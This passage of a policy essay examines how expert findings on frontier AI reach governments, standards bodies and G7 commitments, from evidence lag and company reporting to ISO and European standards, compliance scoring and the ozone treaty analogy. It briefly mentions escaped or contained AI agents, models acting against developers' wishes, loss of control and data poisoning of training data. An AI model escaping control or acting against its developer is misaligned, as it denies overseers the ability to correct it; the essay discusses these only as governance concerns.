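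### How old the evidence is when officials use it

Even complete information loses value as it ages. Suppose the evidence in an assessment is three months old at publication and the next assessment comes out a year later. By then, the evidence officials are using is 15 months old. If they consult the assessment evenly over the year, the evidence is nine months old on average when they use it. In general, the average age is the age at publication plus half the time between assessments.

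The research group Epoch AI combines many AI tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a nine-month delay puts the evidence about 10.5 points behind on average.

| Time between reports | Age at publication | Average age in use | Points behind, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
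| 12 months | 3 months | 9 months | 10.5 |
| 6 months | 3 months | 6 months | 7 |
| 12 months | None | 6 months | 7 |

*The Epoch Brief - November 11, 2026* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November 2026, 5 points above the previous record of 169. An official who relies on a yearly report is working from evidence about 10 points out of date.

The last two rows of the table show that getting evidence from companies three months sooner helps as much as publishing twice as often. Faster access would also not require the experts to write a second report, but governments usually discuss the timetable of assessments instead.

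The actual assessments are slightly more current than the example. The evidence in the International AI Safety Report was about two months old at publication, so it would be eight months old on average over the following year, or a little over 9 points behind. Interim updates reduce this lag. Officials can also allow for the trend themselves, but they cannot easily guess in which areas AI has advanced.

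The index also leaves out much of what a government needs to know. A model could become much better at finding software flaws while its overall score barely changed. The score does not measure how well a model's safeguards work, whether it acts against its developer's wishes or how many people can afford to use it. The trend in public scores also excludes models that companies have not released. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had developed a model more capable than Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). A government that followed only released models would have been further behind than the calculation suggests.

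### Candour and compulsion

That disclosure came from a 186-page risk report that Anthropic updates every three to six months. It supports a common argument for voluntary reporting, that companies reveal more when they do not fear punishment. If disclosing an escaped agent leads to a formal investigation, the next company may describe a similar incident more vaguely or ask its lawyers whether it has to report the incident.

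The Reporting Framework is a fair test of this argument, and the results are not very encouraging. Companies reported voluntarily and faced no penalty for admitting a weakness, yet most of their answers were general, probably because the reports are public and customers, journalists and litigants can read them too. Voluntary reporting also provides no information from companies that choose not to take part.

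Legal deadlines seem to have got more companies to publish safety information, but without making it much more specific. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published and updated fuller safety frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. Two of them, Meta and xAI, have never answered the G7 questionnaire. OpenAI published *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026), on how it had adapted to the EU's rules, two days before the Commission's new powers took effect. The institute campaigns for stricter regulation and might be inclined to credit the law, but it also criticised the frameworks, some of which lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or clear rules on who decides.

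da Mota, Hall and Osborne (2025), in *How Canada Can Advance International AI Governance at the G7*, proposed that states make the G7 reports mandatory, either by law or as a condition of public contracts and funding. They also wanted a council of governments, companies and others to review the answers, because a company that submits incorrect facts currently gets the same recognition as one that is honest. The council is the better half of the proposal. Without one, a legal duty to answer would mostly produce more reports of the kind that Bogen and colleagues found hard to use.

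Governments can require some reports and encourage others. In American aviation, airlines must report accidents, while pilots can report their own near misses to a confidential system run by NASA, and the regulator usually waives penalties for unintentional violations. Rules for AI companies could require reports of actual harm and offer some protection to a company that promptly and confidentially reports a dangerous capability or a contained escape. The protection would need limits, or companies could use it to avoid responsibility for reckless testing.

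### How the four views fare

The case for government testing institutes is strongest here because they can examine a model before its release, although most need the developer's consent. The European AI Office is better placed than the others because it can both test models and demand information, at least after a model is on the market.

The UN Panel has no such powers, although its brief on the Hugging Face incident showed that it can respond quickly to what companies have made public. It may also have an advantage over the G7 in learning from Chinese developers, who cannot answer the G7's questionnaire from China. They might answer questions from a panel that includes Chinese scientists, but nobody has yet shown that they would.

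Independent scientists depend heavily on informal contact with people inside the companies, so they would lose a lot if the OpenAI dismissals made them more cautious. The ageing calculation is also an argument against a yearly report, although scientists could reduce the problem by getting test results earlier while still publishing a full edition once a year.

The evidence that a small group of allies should lead is mixed. The G7 created the Reporting Framework and got most of the leading American developers to take part, which no other group of states has managed with a common questionnaire. But the framework gives members little information that they could not find on the companies' own websites. The more valuable information is spread among the members. The United States has the closest contact with the developers, Britain has an experienced testing institute, and the Commission has the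 legal powers.

The AI Act allows the Commission to exchange confidential information with foreign regulators under an arrangement that protects it. Japan, Britain and Canada could each negotiate such an arrangement without waiting for the American presidency of the G7 to put the subject on the agenda. Each would first need to decide which of its authorities would receive the information and what it could offer the Commission in return.

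## Whether findings become usable technical standards

Suppose the Commission shared a company's report on the flaw-finding model with Japan, and officials on both sides agreed that developers should test for this skill before every release. Developers would still need to know which test to run and how to report the result, details that technical standards usually supply. Many international AI standards come from a joint committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC).

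### How ISO and IEC make a standard

The members of this committee, SC 42, are national standards bodies, such as DIN in Germany and AFNOR in France. They take a new standard through five stages:

1. A national body makes a proposal, and the members usually have 12 weeks to vote on it. Two-thirds of those voting must agree, and at least five countries must promise to supply experts.
2. The experts write a working draft, which often takes a year or so.
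3. National bodies comment on a committee draft for 8 to 16 weeks, and the experts answer each comment. A disputed text can go through this stage more than once.
4. National bodies vote on a nearly finished draft for 12 weeks. If they ask for technical changes, they vote again on the final text for 8 weeks.
5. ISO and IEC publish the standard, and normally review it within five years.

The whole process typically takes about three years, so a proposal made in January 2027 would probably become a standard around the start of 2030.

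To pass the main ballot, a draft needs two-thirds of the votes from participating countries, and no more than a quarter of all votes may be against it. If 30 participating countries vote and 21 approve, the draft fails despite 70 per cent support, because the nine objections are 30 per cent of the votes. A fairly small minority can therefore force more negotiation.

ISO and IEC do not pay the experts. Employers cover their salaries and travel, sometimes with help from a government grant. A large AI company can keep several people on a project for three years, while a professor or a charity has to find the money and the time.

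### The European bodies and harmonised standards

The EU recognises three European standards bodies: CENELEC for electrical engineering, ETSI for telecommunications and much digital technology, and CEN for most other subjects. Experts join CEN and CENELEC through their national standards bodies, whereas companies, universities and government departments can join ETSI directly. An ETSI committee can approve a technical specification without consulting national bodies, but a European Standard also needs a public enquiry and a vote by national bodies.

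A European standard can gain a legal effect that an ISO standard does not have on its own. The Commission first asks one or more of the three European standards bodies for a standard to support a particular law. It then checks the finished text against that law and, if satisfied, cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows this harmonised standard then benefits from a "presumption of conformity". The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that this shifts the burden of proof to public authorities, who would have to show that the company's product breaks the law.

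### Where the AI Act's standards stand

In May 2023 the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards to support the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems, such as software for hiring or law enforcement. The request covers ten areas, including risk management, data quality, logging, human oversight and cybersecurity. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the two bodies missed the original deadline of April 2025 and a later one of August 2025.

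CEN and CENELEC have completed one standard, EN 18286, on how companies should manage the quality of their AI systems. They adopted it on 12 July 2026 and it gained legal effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The October date was almost 41 months after the Commission's request. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says the standard gives companies a clearer way to show that they comply with Article 17 of the Act. But a company could follow EN 18286 exactly and still sell a hiring tool that rejects good candidates, because a separate standard covers accuracy.

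The other standards were still in development in October. For example, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), on logging, was a draft in July. The delay was one reason the EU postponed the rules for high-risk systems. Rules for uses such as hiring will now apply from December 2027, and rules for AI in regulated products from August 2028.

In a newsletter, Adam Leon Smith attributes the delay to the complexity of the standards, a tight timetable and the standards bodies' limited resources. He adds that JTC 21, the joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, is one of the largest and most diverse in memory, so consensus takes a long time. Some of the Act's requirements were also new, with no existing international work for the experts to adapt.

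The experts could not simply adopt ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI. The European Commission told the EU's Ombudsman in February 2026 that it had found this standard unsuitable because of "foundational differences" over the meaning of risk and the purpose of a management system. In February 2025, about a dozen officials had reviewed all the European drafts and found problems with the level of detail and with how the standards fitted together.

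In October 2025 the governing boards of CEN and CENELEC asked JTC 21 to let a small group of already active experts finish six of the most delayed drafts, aiming to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026 (CEN-CENELEC, *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). A smaller group can write faster, but it gives less influence to people who lacked the resources to take part actively from the start.

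None of this work covers frontier AI models as such. As of October 2026, the Commission had not asked for any standards on general-purpose models.

### From British research to a European standard

The process can go much faster. Britain's work on protecting AI systems from attackers went from government research to a European Standard in about two years.

| Date | Step | What changed |
|---|---|---|
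| November 2023 | British and American cybersecurity agencies publish guidelines with partners abroad | Advice for four phases, from design to operation |
| May 2024 | The British government publishes research on AI security and a draft code | Known weaknesses become 12 principles |
| January 2025 | The government publishes the final code of practice, which is voluntary | A 13th principle covers the disposal of data and models |
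| April 2025 | ETSI publishes a technical specification, TS 104 223 | The principles become part of a standards body's text |
| September to November 2025 | ETSI circulates a draft European Standard | National bodies and the public can comment |
| December 2025 | ETSI publishes the European Standard, EN 304 223 | National standards bodies have approved the text |

techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* names the 2023 guidelines and the British code as the two documents on which the standard builds. It took less than eleven weeks to get from the final code to ETSI's specification, mainly because British officials already had a text that they had put out for public comment.

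Data poisoning is an example of a finding that passed through these steps. Researchers knew that attackers can corrupt a model by adding false examples to its training data, and that developers may discover this only after training, if at all. The British code therefore requires developers to document how they obtained and used public training data, a requirement that engineers can follow and auditors can check against the records.

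The 13 principles contain 72 trackable items across five phases of a system's life, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ETSI Unveils New Baseline Requirements for Securing AI*. But a short list of requirements has little room to cover how likely each attack is or how strong the evidence for it was. A small firm that can afford only half of the measures would have to look elsewhere to learn which ones matter most.

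The European stage probably added more to the document's authority than to its content. The April specification, ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models* (2025), has 15 pages, and the September draft had 16. SecurityWorldMarket's *ETSI releases global EN standard for securing AI* reports that national standards organisations reviewed the final text extensively and voted to approve it.

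ETSI's standard does not give companies a presumption of conformity with the AI Act, since its Estonian catalogue entry, EVS's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models* (2025), lists no EU law that it supports. CEN and CENELEC are writing a separate cybersecurity standard for that purpose. ETSI's standard is also limited to attacks on AI systems, where engineers could build on decades of ordinary computer security. A company could follow it to protect the flaw-finding model from theft, but would not learn from it whether the model is too dangerous to release.

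### The G7's own technical work

The software bill of materials for AI is the most detailed of the G7's technical texts. *A shared G7 Vision on Software Bill of Materials for Artificial Intelligence*, from Germany's BSI, set out the general idea in June 2025. Experts from the G7's cybersecurity agencies then worked on the contents from August 2025 to February 2026, and the agencies published the result in May 2026.

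The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) lists 50 elements in seven groups, which cover the list itself, the whole system, its models, its datasets, the infrastructure, security measures and performance. For each model, a supplier would record details such as its version, known limitations and the model it was developed from. Because the list also covers datasets, a hospital could trace poisoned training data as well as faulty software.

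Some elements are too loosely defined to allow comparisons. Suppliers should report "security metrics", for instance, but the agencies did not choose a test, so two suppliers could report unrelated figures. The agencies also considered an element for how autonomously a system acts. They recognised that autonomy matters for cybersecurity, especially with AI agents, but did not make it a separate element and noted that jurisdictions may deal with it differently. Officials who worry about incidents like the Hugging Face break-in would probably have wanted it included.

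The agencies say that their minimum elements are not mandatory and do not create standards. Morgan Lewis, in *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026), still expects them to help companies with some duties under the AI Act. So far, existing standards have influenced the G7's list more than the list has influenced standards. For example, the agencies refer suppliers to ISO and IEC's standard for identifying software. They also mention SPDX, a file format for bills of materials that ISO and IEC published as a standard in 2021. Adding any missing elements to SPDX would be an easy way to bring the G7's list into a formal standard, but apparently no standards body had adopted the list by early December 2026.

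The paper on AI openness that the digital ministers adopted on 29 May is less technical. Digital Policy Alert's *G7 digital and technology ministers adopted vision document on AI openness opportunities* describes the paper's intended readers as governments, AI providers, researchers and civil society. Shared definitions of openness would already be useful in the bill of materials, where suppliers can state whether a model's weights, architecture, data or training are open. The entry will mislead buyers if one supplier calls a model open because anyone can download it, while another uses the word only when the training data is public too. The ISO and IEC standard for AI terminology would be the natural place for common definitions, but the G7's definitions do not seem to have reached it.

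The G7 also has a contact group on digital standards. It is part of work that began in 2021 under Britain's presidency, when digital ministers agreed to cooperate more closely on digital technical standards. Officials can use the group to compare positions before votes in the standards bodies, but they do not write standards there, and no AI standard appears to have come out of it.

### Faster substitutes

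Governments that can't wait three years for a standard have tried other kinds of document. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models took a little over nine months. Thirteen independent experts, including Bengio, led the drafting from the end of September 2024, with comments from companies, academics and civil society groups. They finished on 10 July 2025, about ten weeks late.

The code covers transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Developers of the most capable models promise to assess the risks of cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The experts asked for state-of-the-art evaluations rather than a particular test, so developers can switch to better methods without waiting for a new edition of the code. The drawback is that two developers can use different tests and both claim to comply.

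Even the EU code's management requirements need explaining. Commitment 8 requires a developer to divide responsibility for serious risks into four roles: overseeing the risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring their management, and providing assurance that it works. In October 2026, 15 months after the code came out, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) offered a legal interpretation and a detailed checklist for this one commitment.

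Kroet (2025) reports in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* that campaign groups accused the consultancies that supported the quicker drafting process of having conflicts of interest. The code also has less legal force than a harmonised standard. The Commission regards the two as comparable tools, but the European Parliament points out that only the standard provides a presumption of conformity.

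In 2025, the US standards institute NIST began a pilot in which it publishes very early texts, called "zero drafts". Anyone can comment, including people who do not belong to a standards body. NIST then offers the revised text to a standards body as a starting point. The first drafts cover how to document models and datasets and how to test AI systems. Even if a zero draft saved a year of writing, an ISO standard would still take about two years, because the national bodies would need to comment and vote as usual.

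NIST's drafts can also be useful without being put to a vote. The International Network's July 2026 guidance on automated tests builds on one of them, so testers in several countries could start using similar methods long before ISO finished a standard.

### Consensus and trade rules

Supporters of standards bodies accept that these bodies are slow, but argue that their standards reach many more countries. Under World Trade Organization (WTO) rules, governments should base product regulations on relevant international standards, unless these would be ineffective or inappropriate. Following such a standard also better protects a government against complaints that its rules are a hidden trade barrier. Brazil or Kenya would therefore have a practical reason to use an ISO test for the flaw-finding model, even if it had no interest in a G7 declaration.

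China also takes part in SC 42, so its experts can help write a standard that American companies later use. A standards body that only democracies could join, like the one Hassabis seems to have in mind, would lose this. It would also probably not count as an international body under WTO rules, which require membership to be open to all WTO members.

However, consensus does not guarantee that a standard suits every law. The Commission found ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable for the AI Act even though the standard had international approval. Supporters can reply that trade rules allow such exceptions, and that Europe's experts can bring their own text to ISO later. But until then, a company that sells in several markets may have to follow two different standards for managing its AI.

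### Who can afford to attend

Critics say companies have too much influence. In *Bias baked in* (2025), the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory accuses Microsoft, Amazon, Huawei, IBM, Google and Oracle of helping to create permissive standards that could seriously weaken the AI Act. The group counted 143 members of JTC 21, according to *Big Tech's influence on EU AI standards raises concerns*. About 55 per cent represented companies or consultancies, 23 members came from universities and 13 came from civil society.

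The European Commission replied by citing a March 2025 survey in which civil society groups, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the committee's experts. Both counts could be right if the campaigners counted self-employed consultants as business and the survey counted them as independents. Outsiders cannot check, because the committee's membership is not public. Even Commission officials with access to the committee's files see only which national body appointed each expert.

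The Commission adds that most users of the standards are companies and that the work needs their expertise. The EU also gives an average of about €1.37 million a year to the consumer group ANEC and €366,000 to the European trade union confederation for their work on all standards, not just those for AI. A representative of small firms leads the working group responsible for EN 18286, and ANEC contributed to that standard from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026). The one finished standard is therefore weak evidence that large technology companies control the process.

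One EU programme has given over €7 million to more than 900 standards experts, or roughly €8,000 each on average. That might pay for travel and a few weeks of work, but not for years of meetings.

Secrecy makes the imbalance harder to correct. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), the trade unions' bulletin for outsiders, warns readers that all ongoing projects are confidential. In March 2024 the EU's highest court ruled that the public must have access to harmonised standards, as Euronews (2024) reported. The Commission interprets the ruling as covering only standards it has cited in the Official Journal, not drafts or minutes, so the public gains the right to read the text only after the main choices have been made.

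The EU's Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, investigated after a complaint by Corporate Europe Observatory. The case record with the European Commission's reply shows that in November 2026 she found no maladministration. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that she still asked the Commission to make the standards bodies' work more transparent. Publishing the names of the experts' employers would be a good start and would also settle the dispute over the figures.

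### Value questions and immature science

Critics also worry that standards committees decide questions that belong to elected politicians. Suppose a committee has to say how long the developer of a flaw-finding AI model should wait to release it after warning software makers, and past records show that half of hospitals install a fix within 30 days and 90 per cent within 90 days. Engineers can measure these rates, but they have no special authority to choose the wait. Waiting 30 days would leave more hospitals exposed, while waiting 90 would keep a useful tool from people who defend computer systems for longer.

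The European Parliament and the member states can object to a harmonised standard, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw it, but politicians are unlikely to study every clause. The AI Act itself also leaves many such choices open, for example by requiring an "appropriate" level of accuracy. It would be better for legislators to set the waiting period and for the committee to specify when it starts and how a developer proves that it has waited.

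The state of the science is a more basic obstacle to standards for frontier AI models. The European Commission checks whether the tests in a harmonised standard are reproducible and whether its wording leaves room for arbitrary choices. Tests of frontier models often fail both checks because scores depend heavily on the testers' settings. A standard that fixed one test today might force companies to keep running it after models had learned to recognise it.

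Supporters can reply that committees could start with what experts already agree on. A standard could require every test report to state its margin of error and the settings that the International Network already advises testers to record, even if experts still disagree about which score is dangerous. This would not settle whether ministers should allow a release, but it would make conflicting results easier to explain.

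### Who can supply a good first draft

The British case suggests that a finding becomes a standard fastest when someone gives the standards body a nearly finished text. Government testing institutes are best placed to do this for frontier AI models because they run the tests and have already agreed on some common methods. Their next guidance, on testing AI agents, would be more useful to a standards committee than another general principle.

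A small group of allies can also help start a standards project. ISO and IEC need five countries to promise experts for a new project, and all seven G7 members belong to SC 42, so the G7 could meet that condition alone. The G7 would still need many other countries to vote for the project. The bill of materials shows that G7 specialists can agree on a detailed text within a year when the subject is narrow.

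Independent scientists have less to offer at this stage because their reports review evidence but do not contain test procedures. Individual scientists can still contribute their knowledge to a text, as Bengio and the other experts did with the EU code.

The UN Panel is not allowed to make recommendations, so it is unlikely to produce draft requirements. It could point out what existing tests miss, such as unsafe answers in languages with little digital text. The UN also has its own standards body, the International Telecommunication Union, where governments from developing countries are members and could ask for tests in those languages.

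## Whether states act on expert findings

Even a good standard for testing frontier AI models achieves little if governments ignore it. The G7 cannot force its members to act, so outsiders can only compare what leaders promise at a summit with what their governments do afterwards.

### How researchers score G7 promises

Kirton's G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto has made this comparison every year since 1996. Its volunteers choose some of the leaders' commitments and search public sources for what each member did about them over the following year. For example, the *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report* (van Nieuwstadt and Goheen, 2026) covers 20 of the 148 commitments that leaders made in June 2025.

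A member gets +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance or work in progress, and −1 for doing nothing or acting against the commitment. The European Union counts as an eighth member. The researchers convert an average score into a percentage by adding 1, dividing by 2 and multiplying by 100 (Global Governance Program, *Compliance Coding Manual for International Institutional Commitments*, 2026).

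At Kananaskis, leaders promised to keep investing in programmes that help small firms adopt AI. Six of the eight members scored +1, while Japan and the United States scored 0. The average score is therefore 6 ÷ 8 = 0.75. As a percentage, this is (0.75 + 1) ÷ 2 × 100 = 87.5, which the researchers round to 88 per cent.

They put six of the assessed Kananaskis commitments under the digital economy:

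| Commitment | Average score | Percentage | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help close digital divides | +0.88 | 94% | +1 |
| Sustain AI adoption programmes for small firms | +0.75 | 88% | 0 |
| Promote investment in quantum technology | +1.00 | 100% | +1 |
| Promote security measures that resist quantum computers | +0.75 | 88% | +1 |
| Support training for quantum jobs | +0.75 | 88% | 0 |
| Use AI in energy systems and supply chains | +0.75 | 88% | +1 |

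Together these give the 91 per cent that Kirton reports for the AI, quantum and digital commitments made at Kananaskis, and 84 per cent for the United States. But only two of the six commitments are about AI itself, and both are promises to use more of it.

Kirton's lower figure of 74 per cent covers a longer period. Scott's *G7 France* gives it as the average for 22 assessed commitments on digitalisation, AI and quantum technology, some dating back to 2000. It is an average score rather than the share of commitments kept, so the G7 would still score 50 per cent if every member had started work on every commitment and finished none. For AI alone, Kirton's *G7 AI Governance* (2025) gives an average of 92 per cent, based on only four commitments.

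### Why a high score may mean little

One of those four commitments, from the 2019 summit in Biarritz, was to "continue to explore ways to advance our work on AI" and share research results. Members scored 100 per cent for compliance, but any government that funds AI research would probably have met this commitment. By contrast, the leaders at Kananaskis promised a roadmap for critical minerals markets with a set of minimum criteria. Members scored 31 per cent on that commitment, and none complied fully.

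The scoring rules also make it hard to tell whether a summit changed anything. Assessors do not have to show that a member acted because of its promise, and a member that had already done everything required can get full marks as long as it does not reverse course. These rules are reasonable, since assessors cannot directly observe a government's motives.

In other cases the method may be too harsh, because assessors who find no public evidence give a score of −1. Suppose G7 members promised to warn each other about dangerous models, and the British institute confidentially told its Canadian colleagues about the flaw-finding model. Both governments would have kept their promise, but the assessors would probably have to record a failure.

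The scores also cover only the promises that someone assessed. At the 2024 Apulia summit, G7 leaders committed to closer coordination between their AI institutes, to work towards a shared understanding of risk management. This is among the G7's most relevant promises on using expert knowledge, but Kirton's table has no score for it. By his count, 21 of the 24 AI commitments at the 2018 summit dealt with risks, compared with 8 of 47 in the Kananaskis statement on AI.

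The Evian summit gave the assessors a commitment that is easier to check. *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026) reports that leaders agreed to share data, "impartial evaluations and common standards in assessments methodologies" for AI models. A demanding assessor could check whether two members' institutes had tested the same model by the same method and exchanged the results.

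### From the OECD to the G20

Countries outside the G7 also readily make general promises. In 2018 and early 2019, the OECD asked more than 50 experts from governments, companies, universities, trade unions and civil society to help prepare principles for trustworthy AI. Its members adopted the resulting recommendation on 22 May 2019. Six non-members, including Argentina, Brazil and Peru, also signed up, bringing the total to 42 countries.

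Eighteen days later, under Japan's presidency, G20 ministers took up the text. The G20 includes China, Russia, India, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia and South Africa, none of which had signed the OECD's version. The G20 (2019) "supports" the five principles, which ask those who develop and use AI to respect values such as fairness, transparency and safety. It gives a weaker endorsement to the five recommendations for governments, on matters such as research funding and workers' skills, which it only "takes note of".

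The OECD's work had a more definite effect on European law. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act defined AI partly by a list of programming techniques. Legislators replaced this with a definition based on the OECD's. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats the shared definition as an example of how domestic law borrows terms from voluntary texts. The change matters to companies because the definition helps decide which products the Act covers.

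Japan brought the principles to the G20, but its 2025 AI law uses its own wording rather than the OECD's definition of AI, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding Japan's AI Promotion Act*.

### What the Hiroshima Friends Group has changed

Japan has also recruited supporters for the Hiroshima AI Process. Its prime minister launched the Friends Group in May 2024 with 49 countries and regions, most of them OECD members, according to CSIS's *Shaping Global AI Governance*. By August 2026 it had 69 countries and the European Union, 春夏冬 reports. The October 2025 list in *Latest Update on the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group and Partners’ Community* (2025), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, includes India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and the United States, but not China, Brazil or South Africa.

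Joining the Hiroshima AI Process Friends requires little more than supporting the spirit of the process. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications reports in *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting of the Hiroshima AI Process Friends* (2026) that 34 of the 66 members attended the group's meeting in Tokyo in March 2026. Brazil attended as an observer.

The action plan from that meeting (Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group, 2026) consists of voluntary workshops, seminars, training and websites, with no promises to change laws. The most practical item is probably Japan and Singapore's comparison of the Hiroshima code with the AI guide of ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states. A company in Jakarta could use it to avoid answering similar questions twice. The World Bank and Japan also planned courses to build AI skills in member countries.

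In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) examined the laws of jurisdictions with no frontier AI developer, including the EU and Friends Group members such as Chile, Kenya and Nigeria. They looked for rules on assessing risks, evaluating models, prohibiting dangerous conduct and reporting serious incidents.

Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions addressed at least three of these subjects, but only 22 per cent of the provisions were in binding law. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction legally required developers to have their models evaluated. Almost every evaluation body in the sample lacked the power to act on its own findings. So if an evaluation body in a Friends Group country discovered that the flaw-finding model could break into hospital systems, it could warn the health ministry but probably could not delay the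 model's release.

The mapping by Schwab and colleagues suggests that governments have adopted the vocabulary of AI safety faster than the obligations. The researchers did not set out to measure the influence of the Hiroshima process, so their results cannot show that the process failed. Some countries may have used its ideas in guidance, and Kenya and Nigeria were drafting demanding duties for AI providers.

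Maremonti sees more influence, arguing that Japan's guidance and President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI incorporated Hiroshima principles. She also cites EU officials who said that the drafting of the AI Act drew on the Hiroshima process. Those officials were in a position to know, but the American example is weaker because Biden signed the order on 30 October 2023, the same day that G7 leaders published the code. American officials worked on both, so the G7 may well have taken the ideas from Washington. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

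Companies may also change their behaviour in countries that have no binding rules. Schwab and colleagues describe one view that developers can keep the same model everywhere and give only European customers the full documentation. Others reply that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself, so building a less safe version for Brazil would be expensive. If they are right, a Brazilian hospital could benefit from European rules that its government did not help write.

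### China's objections and proposals

China supported the G20 principles even though OECD members had written the text they were based on. That suggests it objects less to the content of such texts than to groups that exclude it. On 18 October 2023, twelve days before the Hiroshima code came out, China released its Global AI Governance Initiative. The initiative opposed drawing ideological lines and forming exclusive groups to obstruct other countries' AI development. It also criticised technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures", a phrase that fits the American export controls on advanced chips, which Washington had tightened the day before.

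The initiative calls for every country to have equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever its size or political system, and for talks on setting up an international institution under the UN. In July 2024, the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution, supported by the United States, on helping developing countries build AI capacity. A year later, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, likely to be based in Shanghai.

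These proposals also serve Chinese interests. The host of a new organisation has more influence over its staff and agenda, and wider access to open-weight models would mean more users for Chinese companies. But China also acknowledges the risks that worry the G7. It signed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023, and its 2024 AI safety framework includes the risk that people lose control of AI.

Bitter observes that the G7's arrangements leave out China, so the group's claim to speak for the world remains doubtful. Taira (2026), a former Japanese digital minister, argues in *From Hiroshima to the AI Age* that global rules have to include China. A G7 agreement to delay dangerous models would do little to protect hospitals if a Chinese developer could release an equivalent model the next week.

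### What developing countries ask for

Developing countries mostly ask for things that safety rules do not provide. In April 2025, African governments meeting in Kigali called for a $60 billion fund for AI on the continent. That July, the leaders of BRICS, which includes Brazil, India, South Africa and Ethiopia as well as China and Russia, called for the UN to have a central role in AI governance. They also asked for fair access to the technology, cooperation on open-source AI and respect for each country's right to make its own rules.

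Researchers from Brazil, South Africa and India, writing with colleagues from richer countries, have made more specific requests of the G7 than these official positions do. *Reducing Global Imbalances in AI*, by Bioni, Pigatto and colleagues, calls for enforceable guarantees of access to computing power, data and models, because a few providers can now withdraw that access. It also calls for smaller models that work in local languages, and purchasing standards that developing economies can meet. On risk, it suggests that the G7 add common indicators and peer review to the Hiroshima process and coordinate with the UN Panel.

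A Kenyan health minister has little reason to support adopting a G7 test if it only adds costs for the country's companies. The offer is much better if it comes with early warnings, money for hospital security and access to models that find flaws. The negotiators who protected the ozone layer faced a similar problem in persuading countries to join.

### How the ozone panels changed a treaty

In the 1970s, chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, could destroy the ozone that protects people from ultraviolet radiation. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, before scientists had established what caused the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. They agreed to halve the consumption of five CFCs by the end of the 1990s.

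The negotiators expected the evidence to change, so they wrote revision into the treaty. Its process works roughly like this:

1. At least every four years, governments review the controls, and they convene expert panels at least a year beforehand.
2. One panel assesses the state of the ozone layer, another the effects on health and the environment, and a third the technology and costs of replacing the chemicals.
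3. Committees under the technology panel study particular uses, such as refrigeration or firefighting. Their members include engineers from companies that make or use the chemicals.
4. Governments negotiate over the findings. They can tighten limits on chemicals already in the treaty by an "adjustment", which binds all parties without a new round of ratification. Adding a chemical takes an amendment, which countries must ratify.

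The technology panel's first report, in 1989, concluded that countries could cut the five CFCs by at least 95 per cent by 2000. The next year in London, governments agreed to phase them out completely by 2000. In 1992 they brought the deadline for developed countries forward to 1996.

In *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), Parson gives the technology panels much of the credit. Their members knew which substitutes worked in a factory, which neither diplomats nor atmospheric chemists could judge. An engineer who told a committee that an electronics plant could clean circuit boards without CFCs might also try it back at work, so the assessment helped create the progress it described.

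Scientific evidence also influenced companies directly. In March 1988, an international panel organised by NASA reported that ozone had declined over much of the Northern Hemisphere. Nine days later DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, announced that it would stop making them. It had earlier promised to do so if reputable evidence showed harm. DuPont also expected to sell the substitutes, so the findings were not its only reason, but the timing strongly suggests that they influenced the decision.

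Financial help persuaded some countries to join the Montreal Protocol when the science alone had not. China and India objected to paying for damage to the ozone layer that richer countries had mostly caused. In 1990 governments created a fund to cover developing countries' extra costs, and both joined within two years. The treaty also restricted trade in ozone-depleting chemicals with countries outside it. Every UN member state eventually joined, and parties have phased out about 99 per cent of the controlled chemicals.

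The same system worked less well when alternatives were expensive. Developed countries were supposed to stop using methyl bromide, a pesticide, by 2005, but American strawberry growers kept getting exemptions for more than a decade. Panels with industry experts can speed up a change that companies can afford, but they have much less effect when an important industry says it cannot manage without the product.

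### Why AI is harder

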